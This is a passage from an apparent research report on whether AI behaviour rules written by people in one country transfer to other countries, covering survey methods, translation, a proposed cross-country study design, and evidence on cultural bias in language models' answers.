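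A simple check is to calculate, for each person, the share of ratings at either end of the scale and the average rating, which shows a tendency to agree with everything. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) did this with 36 ratings per participant, then repeated the analysis after subtracting each person's average from their ratings and dividing by that person's standard deviation.

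This adjustment also removes real differences in overall approval. If people in one country dislike everything the chatbot writes, their adjusted ratings will average zero like everyone else's. Organisers should therefore report both the raw and the adjusted ratings, and add a yes-or-no question about whether each reply is acceptable. In the example above, 70% would probably say yes in both countries.

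### Translation and concepts without an equivalent

Survey researchers used to check translations by back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language and the organiser compares the two versions. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, a chapter of guidelines for international surveys, no longer recommend it. A clumsy word-for-word translation can match the original perfectly when translated back and still mislead local readers, while a good translation may not match.

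The guidelines instead recommend translating as a team. Two translators work separately, a reviewer goes over both versions with them, and an adjudicator settles the wording. The team then tests the translation on local people and keeps a record of its decisions. The translation of a single word can change survey results. Some health questionnaires offer "fair" as the answer between "good" and "poor", and inconsistent translations of "fair" changed the pattern of answers in surveys from China, Germany, Sweden and the United States.

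Some concepts have no ready equivalent in another language. Japanese speakers use a borrowed English word for privacy, while the Chinese word *xiao*, usually translated as "filial piety", covers care, respect and obedience owed to parents. A translator can instead describe the conduct a rule requires, such as "the chatbot should not reveal what a user has told it". This is clearer but narrower than "respect privacy", so the people who wrote the rule should approve the description. Organisers should keep separate lists of the rules they couldn't translate and the rules people rejected.

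People in different countries can associate the same value with different behaviour, even when it is translated well. Hanel and colleagues gave Brazilian and British students descriptions of acts and asked which of six values each act promoted. Both groups clearly favoured the intended value for 86 of 137 acts. But for "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of the British students chose freedom and 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline. A rule that a chatbot should encourage self-discipline could win support in both countries from people who expect different replies. Organisers should therefore attach example replies to the rules before anyone votes.

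### How much of the variation lies between countries?

A difference between national averages doesn't show how much people within each country disagree. Suppose equal numbers of people from the towns and countryside of two countries rate a rule from 0 to 10.

| | Towns | Countryside | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Country B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The overall average is 5. Each national average is 1 point away from it, so the variance between countries is 1² = 1. Each group is 2 points away from its national average, so the variance between groups within countries is 2² = 4. If the variance between individuals within each group is 5, the total is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Countries account for 10% of the variation, groups within countries for 40%, and individuals for 50%.

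A's townspeople are closer in their values to B's townspeople than to A's rural residents. If an organiser recruited only in A's towns, the resulting ruleset would suit B's towns better than A's countryside.

With real data, analysts use a multilevel model for this calculation, because small groups differ by chance even when the populations they come from don't. Careless answers count as variation between individuals, which makes the share of variation between countries look smaller than it is.

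Two countries can have opposite majorities even when 90% of the variation in ratings lies within them. If the ratings within each country in the example follow a bell curve, about 62% of people in A and 38% in B would rate the rule above 5.

Hanel and colleagues cite an estimate that country accounts for 2 to 12% of the variation between individuals in broad personal values. But the share depends heavily on the question. *Les Misérables*, an analysis of 1.8 million survey responses, found that country accounted for 24% of the variation in low life satisfaction but only 9% of the variation in recent stress, anger, worry and sadness. An organiser may therefore find more agreement across countries on abstract values than on specific policies.

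Nationality is a crude stand-in for culture because religion, class and language vary within countries and cross borders. Yao and colleagues therefore recruited by region in China and by ethnic group in Singapore. On one questionnaire, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures.

Nations are still worth studying, since their people share laws, schools and news media. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested whether social make-up explained why chatbots' answers were closer to some Europeans' views than to others'. They reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, and the national differences hardly shrank. An organiser can run the same check on endorsement of the rules. If reweighting removes most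 of the gap between two countries, the rules probably divide social groups more than nations.

### Running discussions in another country

Group discussion is harder to use in other countries than a questionnaire. Contradicting a stranger is normal in some places but embarrassing in others, especially for a young person speaking to an elder. If participants hide their disagreement, they will appear to agree in the transcript but not in their private ratings. Organisers can compare transcripts with private ratings in each country, hold some groups for younger people only, and let participants submit objections in writing.

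Participants may avoid open disagreement for reasons other than culture. For *Global facilitation revisited*, Morán, Stasiak and colleagues interviewed 19 of the 20 small-group facilitators from the Global Assembly, which brought together 100 people from around the world online in 2021 to discuss climate change. Participants rarely disagreed openly, and 76% of the 70 who answered the final survey thought that few or none of the others held different views. But many facilitators blamed short sessions, difficult reading and what they saw as one-sided information. Organisers should rule out these problems before they attribute a lack of disagreement to culture.

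The assembly held its discussions in English, and 64% of its members needed translation. Some facilitators worried that translators and local hosts were passing on answers that participants hadn't given, or trying to influence the discussion. Answers given in a second language can also lose detail. Hanel and colleagues had Indian students describe values in English and struggled to interpret some of the replies. The researchers suspect the students' English was good enough for ratings but not for open questions.

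A study of transfer therefore works better with separate groups in each local language, local moderators, and rules drafted from transcripts in that language. Software can help with the transcripts. At a 2026 citizens' assembly in Luxembourg, a phone on each table transcribed the conversation in the table's own language, according to DemNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly*. However, a recording device may silence people who distrust the organiser.

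That distrust can be specific to a country. Participants may suspect that a foreign company is collecting their religious or political views, or tell foreign visitors what the visitors seem to want to hear. Organisers can measure how much answers depend on who runs the groups by randomly assigning half the groups to each of two local institutions, such as a university and a religious charity.

Online meetings cause further differences. Members of the Global Assembly lost their connections, joined late at night after work, or dropped out temporarily during extreme weather. Organisers can provide a room with a reliable connection or hold the meetings in person. But if one country's groups meet online and another's in a community hall, any difference in their rules could come from the meeting format.

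Adapting the procedure to each country creates the same difficulty. If young people write their objections in one country and say them aloud in another, the discussions differ in format as well as country. But using the same format everywhere favours the country where it is familiar. The organiser can run both formats in every country, assign groups to them at random, and check whether the format changes the rules the groups produce.

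### A complete study

Suppose an organiser wants to test transfer between three countries, A, B and C. The organiser first names the target population in each country and the groups whose results it will report separately, such as rural residents and religious minorities.

**Scenarios.** In each country, several writers from different backgrounds write 30 scenarios in the local language. A team translates 12 from each country to make a shared set of 36, and keeps the rest for local use and later tests. Local people could choose the scenarios, as in the study by Yao and colleagues, where participants used a scenario only if they rated it at least 4 for cultural importance, realism and cultural distinctiveness. A test of transfer should drop the distinctiveness requirement, because choosing scenarios on which cultures are likely to differ makes transfer look worse than it would be in ordinary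 use.

Each country recruits two separate panels, each with six focus groups of six people. Each panel produces its own ruleset without seeing the others. Comparing the two panels from one country gives a baseline for how much rulesets differ within a country. If two panels from the same country share 60% of their rules, and panels from different countries share 55%, most of the difference between countries comes from asking different people, which would also produce differences within one country.

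Coders who don't know where the rules came from judge whether two rules would require the same reply in the same scenario. They should also compare the reasons behind the rules. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation. The one from Singapore cared mainly about accuracy, and the one from China about public safety and social order. Rules based on these reasons could require different replies when a true report might cause panic.

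**Cross-endorsement.** The two panels in each country combine their rules, and a new representative sample of about 1,000 people per country judges all three rulesets. Participants see example replies but aren't told where the rules came from. They judge each rule individually and each ruleset as a whole, because the two kinds of judgment can differ, as they did when Bell and colleagues compared two constitutions. A few rules reverse what the panels wanted, to help identify people who agree with everything.

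The organiser then calculates how much more each population supports its own rules than the other's. Suppose 90% of people in A endorse A's rules and 70% endorse B's, while 72% of people in B endorse A's rules and 60% endorse B's. The average home advantage is ((90 − 70) + (60 − 72)) / 2 = 4 percentage points. Averaging the two differences keeps the organiser from mistaking a generally poor ruleset, or a generally critical population, for a failure of transfer. In this example, B's rules are less popular than A's in both populations.

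**Models.** The developer trains one model on each country's ruleset and another on its own rules. It trains each of these four models twice, with different random seeds, so that chance differences in training aren't mistaken for effects of the rules. It keeps everything else the same, including the mix of languages in the training messages.

**Blind ratings.** People who took no part in the earlier steps write messages in their own language and compare replies from two models in random order. They say which reply they prefer overall, then which is more accurate, better written and closer to what they think is right. The separate questions are needed because overall preferences reveal little about values. When Yao and colleagues analysed people's reasons for preferring one chatbot reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects, 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and only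 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values.

### What would count as failure

The organiser has to publish the criteria before collecting any data, because almost any result can look like partial success afterwards. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and a developer might want stricter ones for rules that users can't change.

| Question | Result that counts as failure in country B |
|---|---|
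| Does the procedure work? | Fewer than three-quarters of returning participants consider the rules faithful to what they said, or wide private disagreement rarely appears in the discussions |
| Do people produce the same rules? | Panels from A and B share at least 15 percentage points fewer rules than two panels from the same country |
| Do they endorse A's rules? | Support is below two-thirds in the national sample, or below half in any group named in advance |
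| Does A's model serve them? | On fit with their values, raters in B prefer their own country's model in more than 55% of comparisons |

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that transfer succeeded, because a small study could miss a large difference. For the last test, about 1,540 comparisons by different people would give a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. If raters in B chose their own country's model 52% of the time, the plausible range would be 49.5 to 54.5%, and A's model would pass because the whole range is below 55%. If they chose it 54% of the time, the range would extend past 55%, and the result would be undecided.

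When one country rejects a few provisions of an otherwise popular ruleset, the developer doesn't have to discard the whole ruleset or impose it unchanged. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision includes the main wording and the minority's alternative, with a record of who proposed each and why. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group of people, and concerns values rather than facts. An underdetermined provision is left open until the model is in use, for instance when two countries' laws conflict.

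Beltoft and colleagues designed this scheme for a national model, with Denmark as their example, but it also suits rules that one country supports and another rejects. The model could present both positions, follow the main wording by default and the alternative in places where it applies, or refer the matter to a person. They argue that the same body should draft both versions, because otherwise the minority's text will tend to be worse written.

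## What the evidence on transfer shows

Nobody appears to have run a full test of transfer, in which people in one country write rules and people in another judge both the rules and a model trained on them. Researchers have studied parts of the problem by comparing what people in several countries want from a chatbot, measuring whose opinions models' answers resemble, and training models to fit particular countries. Some of these studies are very large, but they show more about how populations differ than about whether one population's rules would serve another.

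### Do people in different countries want different answers?

The Moral Machine, a 2018 experiment on self-driving cars, suggested that moral preferences may differ across cultures. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories and found, for example, that the preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. But the participants chose to take part after coming across a website, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. Bigman and Gray later showed that the format also hid people's wish for equal treatment. And choices about car crashes are weak evidence of how a chatbot should talk to someone.

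PRISM, the 2024 collection of chatbot ratings, is more relevant. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that more than 40% were from the United States and Britain and over 65% were white. Only 1% of the comparisons were in a language other than English. Just one person rated the answers to each message, so if a Kenyan and a Briton rated answers differently, they may have had different values or have been discussing different things.

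*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems by showing the same messages to large samples in five countries. YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, and matched them to the population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday messages, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked the best of four short answers to each. Participants read the messages and answers in their own country's language, except that half of the Indian participants read them in English.

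For most messages, the answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress physical and economic security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. In the paper's example, a user is struggling with a loss. A traditional answer might mention the support of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. Of the four answers to each of these messages, two took opposite ends of a dimension, one took the middle, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

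On the first dimension, the secular answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the traditional answer 0. A person's score was the average of their choices, excluding messages where they picked the ordinary answer. The scores looked much alike in all five countries, centred on the middle and spread widely to both sides. The dimensions that separate nations in the World Values Survey did not explain differences between nations here.

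The spread within countries probably overstates how much people disagree, because each participant judged only about seven messages on each dimension. If everyone had picked among the three value-laden answers at random, the average score would still have been 0.5, and about 95% of people would have scored between 0.2 and 0.8. An analyst could separate lasting preferences from chance by scoring each person on half of their messages and checking how well that score predicts their choices on the other half.

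The similarity between countries is harder to put down to chance, because samples of 3,000 would show even small differences in the averages. But careless answers could have made real differences look smaller by pulling every country towards the middle. The selection of replies shown to participants could have had the same effect, because a Llama model wrote all of them and a reply that only people in one country would think of was unlikely to be included.

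The most likely explanation is the subject matter, as the researchers also suggest. People taking the World Values Survey say how important God is in their lives and whether abortion is justifiable, while these participants compared replies about headlines and travel. Rules for everyday requests may therefore transfer fairly well even if rules about religion or sex do not. Privacy may be another exception, since Brazil and Germany differed widely on personalised answers in the Stanford polls.

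People's choice of subjects also differs between countries. Yao and colleagues built Re³Culture, a dataset of more than 6,000 questions with answers, by having participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore pick questions they considered important and distinctive in their culture. Family, education, work and personal choices were among the most popular topics in all four countries, but Singaporeans picked religion and politics about 2 percentage points more often than the four-culture average. A ready-made set of scenarios could miss some of what people in Singapore most want to discuss.

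The same study compared several ways of estimating a culture's values. A small random subset of the culture's own members came closer to the full sample than people from another culture did. This comparison favours the subset because it is part of the full sample. Comparing two separate samples from the same culture would be fairer. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of using people from a neighbouring country as stand-ins.

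### What models' answers leave out

Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the same 60 messages to 21 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In English, nearly all the models' scores leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human participants matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The other 59% made choices that were more traditional or more concerned with security than the models' usual answers. The study doesn't show whether they would dislike those answers, because participants never rated them.

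The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. When a small Llama model wrote an introduction to an essay about Wikipedia, its English version mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi version emphasised free access, neutrality and saving time. An Indian who switches between English and Hindi may therefore get answers that reflect different values, although nobody decided that Hindi speakers should get those values.

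The models' uniformity is a problem for anyone who collects preferences, because developers usually draw several answers independently from one model and ask people to choose among them. When the researchers drew four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one based on survival values. If every message were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, the 15% figure would mean that about 4% of single answers were traditional (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15), and a developer would have to draw 57 answers for a 90% chance of getting one.

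Simply instructing one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" worked much better. This method is called negatively correlated sampling because each answer makes a similar one less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-based one rose to 53%.

They then tested whether a model could learn each of the four kinds of value from such sets. An AI judge picked the answer that best fitted the value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned versions beat the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time, no better than chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they won about 70 to 90% of the time. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the test shows what a model can learn from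 the data but not whether people would be happier with the model.

Participants in a varied sample also need varied answers to choose from. Devout participants who see four secular answers can only say which one they dislike least, and their choices will look like everyone else's. Before concluding that two countries agree, organisers should check that each set of answers includes the ones that different participants are likely to want.

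### Do they agree on how an AI should behave?

Evidence that people in different countries agree on rules for AI is weaker than it looks, because most exercises have few participants per country. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues survey about 1,000 people at a time on AI, across dozens of countries. The results can show which concerns are common worldwide, but the national samples are too small to compare countries. If 1,000 participants were split equally among 60 countries, each country would have about 17, with a margin of error of 24 percentage points either way.

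OpenAI reports that participants in its 2025 exercise largely agreed with the Model Spec, but this result pools 19 countries. Each message had about 17 judges, of whom presumably a third were American, leaving about 11 for the other 18 countries. Most countries would have had one judge or none on a given message, too few for any later analysis to show whether, say, Kenyans and Japanese people disagreed about it.

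The follow-up study of the CoVal criteria by Hitzig and colleagues is also a small test of transfer, because its 297 new participants came from 31 countries. The criteria predicted the new participants' choices about as well as the choices of the people who had rated and written them.

This result is encouraging, but it pools all 31 countries, which averaged fewer than ten newcomers each. The criteria might have worked well in some countries and failed in others. Many of the criteria also concern quality more than values. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion is that the answer should include evidence from real trials. People with opposite views on welfare could both prefer an answer that does.

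OpenAI's requirement that participants read English may make countries look more alike than they are. People who read English in other countries may have studied abroad, work for international companies or follow American media, so their views are likely to be closer to Americans' views than those of other people in their country. Suppose that 80% of Americans favour a rule. In another country, 80% of the people who read English favour it too, but only 40% of the others do. If one person in ten there reads English, national support is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44%. A survey in English would show no difference between the countries, although the real gap is 36 percentage points.

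A more direct test would be to ask people in other countries to vote on a finished ruleset. For instance, nobody appears to have put the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI to a representative sample outside the United States. This would cost no more than an ordinary survey plus careful translation, and it would show which principles people elsewhere reject.

### Does the procedure work in other countries?

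Klingefjord and colleagues tried the moral graph only with Americans and left open whether it would work in places such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Bergman and colleagues left it to others to hold their focus groups outside the United States. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either study in another country. The Stanford polls show that organisers can hold structured discussions about AI in many countries, but participants rated proposals that others had written.

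The moral graph raises practical as well as cultural doubts. In some countries, people who fear that the government reads their messages may give safe answers when the chatbot asks for personal stories. People who regard religious teaching as the source of wisdom may object to a majority vote on which values are wiser. A trial could check for both problems by asking participants afterwards what they had held back and whether they accept the comparison.

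Some simpler procedures have worked in several countries. Before their main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of the same five countries. Participants judged ten sets of answers, described a better answer if none suited them, and wrote their own ideal answers to four more messages. Researchers then coded the values in what participants had written. The traditional–secular and survival–self-expression dimensions stood out, so the main survey concentrated on them. The samples were small and unrepresentative, but the study shows that people in all five countries could say what they wanted in their own words.

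Yao and colleagues had more than 150 participants in each of their four Asian cultures. For each question, participants ranked the values that should guide the answer, wrote the answer, and listed what to avoid. A language model judged that 95.3% of the answers fitted the stated values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell only to 84.5%, so this test was not demanding. The share of answers that clearly followed the order of the values fell more sharply, from 34.9% to 12.5%. People could evidently do the task and mostly did it coherently. But each worked alone, so the study doesn't show whether a discussion would work equally well in Tokyo and Singapore.

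Recruitment caused more trouble than the tasks did. In a separate exercise, Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the same five countries to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons of answers. They asked the vendor for a sample that matched the people who use generative AI in each country, but the sample they got was quite different.

| Country | Participants | Aged 18–34 | Men | Finished post-secondary education |
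|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| France | 505 | 45% | 50% | 77% |
| India | 1,192 | 74% | 69% | 82% |
| Italy | 531 | 48% | 56% | 75% |
| United States | 672 | 42% | 55% | 77% |

The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but people in some groups were less likely to go on to do the work. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by live video call. Although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages, all the instructions were in English, and participants had to explain their choices in English so that staff could check the quality. Needing English probably helps explain why the Indian participants were so highly educated.

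The team recruited a second time to reach missing groups, then used Flanigan and colleagues' selection algorithm to pick a subset of 2,215 people who roughly matched their countries on age, gender and ethnicity. It could not match them on education and warns users not to treat the subset as fully representative. Anyone using an American procedure abroad should expect similar problems and budget for local staff who can check answers in the local language.

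### Whose opinions do models' answers resemble?

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this question, treats a model as if it were another country. The study put questions from the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 measures combined, the model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

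The researchers then calculated how closely the model's answers matched each nation's averages. The match was weaker for nations more culturally distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a distance score. Cultural distance thus accounted for about half of the variation in how well the answers matched. The match was also closer for more developed nations, with a correlation of 0.85. Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies wrote most of the training text.

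The model in that study is long out of date, but Atari said in an interview that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and that the results hardly changed (MacAndrew, 2026, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*). This is compatible with the shift that Zhang and Milli's team saw in Hindi, because the European languages made less difference in their tests too.

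Wightman and colleagues tested ten recent models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, against 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. To score agreement on each question, they divided the distance between the model's answer and the person's by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. Agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria. The gap was 0.09, which on a question with five options means the models' answers were on average less than half a step further from Bulgarians' answers than from Swedes'.

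Agreement with the models also varied within countries. It was higher among richer and better-educated people and lower among religious people, especially Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. For most of the models, a person's country alone explained 15 to 22% of the variation in agreement, about as much as 15 social characteristics together. A poor Bulgarian Muslim is therefore likely to agree with a model less than either the average Bulgarian or the average Muslim does.

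The scores are less useful for ranking models. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle one scores 0.76 and a model that always picks an end scores 0.60, though neither uses any information about the people. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's largest model had the highest overall scores and also tended to pick the midpoint. The researchers found that such response patterns did not explain the main differences between groups.

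Telling a model which country to imitate only partly corrects its answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers similar to those from Catholic European countries. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's, and they varied much less than real people's answers do. Yao and colleagues found the same lack of variety for the four Asian cultures they studied. The models' answers also matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and matched what participants thought their community valued better than what they valued themselves. An organiser who replaces a foreign focus group with simulated participants will therefore mostly get the country's best-known views.

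None of these studies shows whether a model serves people well, which depends on more than whether they share its opinions. An Ethiopian who disagrees with a model's opinions may still value its help with chemistry. Shared opinions matter most when users ask for guidance on family, faith or politics. On those subjects, the evidence that models lean Western is consistent enough that developers should have to show that their models treat non-Western users fairly.

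### Can training fit a model to another country?

PLURAL is a dataset meant to correct cultural bias without recruiting new participants. Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, and released data for 100 people in each of 20 countries. They used language models to turn a person's answers to related questions into a dilemma in which those values would matter, with one reply the person would be expected to prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English.

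The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with an older survey of middle managers in each country. In India, Brazil and Japan, people also picked which reply was more typical of their country's values.

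| Country | Fall in error compared with the untrained model | Chance that people picked its reply over the untrained model's | Chance that people picked its reply over that of a model trained on Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 27.7% | 72% | 62% |
| Japan | 15.7% | 71% | Not tested |
| Brazil | Between the figures for Japan and India | 58% (not significant) | 52% (not significant) |
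| Malaysia and Zimbabwe | Between the figures for Japan and India | Not tested | Not tested |

Training reduced the error significantly in all five countries, whereas telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3%. Using real survey answers also seems to have helped. In India, examples based on invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while the same number of examples from PLURAL reduced it by 18.1%.

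The gains were partial, and even in India nearly three-quarters of the error remained. The five trained models were also far more alike than the five countries, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries. Training the models to imitate the preferred replies, instead of learning from pairs, raised this to 30%, so part of the problem lies in the training method.

The human test favoured the method because it used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. It therefore doesn't show how often users would notice a difference in ordinary conversations. The judges also had to say what was typical of the country, not what they wanted themselves. A young woman in Delhi could correctly identify a reply about obeying her parents as typically Indian but not want to receive it. The judges were disproportionately young and male, which makes their view of what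 is typical less reliable.

People's survey answers also only weakly predict their choices in specific dilemmas. Yao and colleagues used questionnaire answers to predict which of two values people would put first in a concrete situation, and the predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PLURAL relies on language models to make the same kind of inference from general values to particular cases. The models may draw on stereotypes to do this, although the researchers checked examples by hand and report that they generally reflected the survey answers.

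Yao's team avoided this leap by asking the people concerned to judge concrete situations. But the team's main analyses deal with how to define a culture's values, and do not report whether a model trained on the data serves any population better or worse. The obvious next experiment is to train one model on Re³Culture and another on PLURAL, then ask people in the four cultures which model's reply they would want, without telling them which model wrote each one.

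### One shared core, national defaults or personal settings?

A developer can respond to these differences by keeping one set of rules for everyone, setting different defaults for different countries, or letting each user choose. The best option depends on whether people disagree mostly within countries or between them.

Suppose two countries of equal size disagree about whether a chatbot should mention faith when it consoles someone. In one case, 70% of people in the first country and 45% in the second want a secular reply. In another, the figures are 90% and 10%. The last column assumes that the default is secular and that only a fifth of dissatisfied users change their personal setting.

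| Where people disagree | Get the reply they want under one shared default | Under national defaults | Under one shared default with a personal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly within countries (70% and 45%) | 57.5% | 62.5% | 66% |
| Mostly between countries (90% and 10%) | 50% | 90% | 60% |

National defaults help only slightly in the first case, where even a setting that most people ignore does better, but they are far better in the second. In the Community Alignment survey, everyday requests look more like the first case. Few studies have tested this on contested subjects with samples large enough to tell, so a developer should measure the split for each rule before setting any national default.

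National defaults also risk stereotyping users, which the table doesn't show. In the second case, a tenth of each country still gets the unwanted reply, and the developer now also tells them that this is their country's way. If they belong to a religious minority or are gay, they may have turned to a chatbot precisely because people around them share the majority's view. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dilemma: treating users as typical of their country risks stereotyping them, while ignoring national tendencies erases real cultural differences. One way to avoid both problems is to ask users about their norms, as participants in the Industry-Wide Forum wanted.

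Even a culture's majority puts different values first on different subjects. Averaged over the four cultures in Re³Culture, conformity ranked above self-direction on questions about law and rights, but far below it on personal life choices. A default that made a chatbot generally more deferential in East Asia would therefore be wrong for many personal conversations.

Governments may also want to influence national defaults. A default that began as respect for local custom could become a rule against criticising the ruling party. Developers can limit this risk by publishing every local change, the reason for it and who asked for it, and by letting users turn the change off unless the law forbids that.

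Personal settings avoid most of these problems, but they suit only rules that mainly affect the user. An employer, for example, should not be able to choose a chatbot that helps reject women, however sincere the employer's values. Settings also favour people who know about them. A chatbot that infers users' preferences from conversations would reach more people, but it would have to profile their religion and politics and might guess wrong.

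Some rules therefore have to be the same for everyone. A localised version of OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, could keep the rules that no user can override and vary the defaults. It is hard to decide which rules to fix without exporting the developer's own values. One possible test is support in every country, but very few rules would pass if the score multiplied support across many groups. Such a test is also wrong for rules that protect people from a majority.

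Equality between men and women is the clearest example. In PLURAL, training hardly changed the models' answers on this dimension, perhaps because existing safety training counteracts it. To match some countries more closely, a model might have to answer that men have a stronger claim to jobs. Agarwal and colleagues leave it open whether that would be faithful representation or harmful bias. A developer that refuses to adapt its model imposes a value on some users, but adapting it puts the national average ahead of the views of many women whose answers went into that average. The developer should at least find out what those women want before it changes the model for their country.
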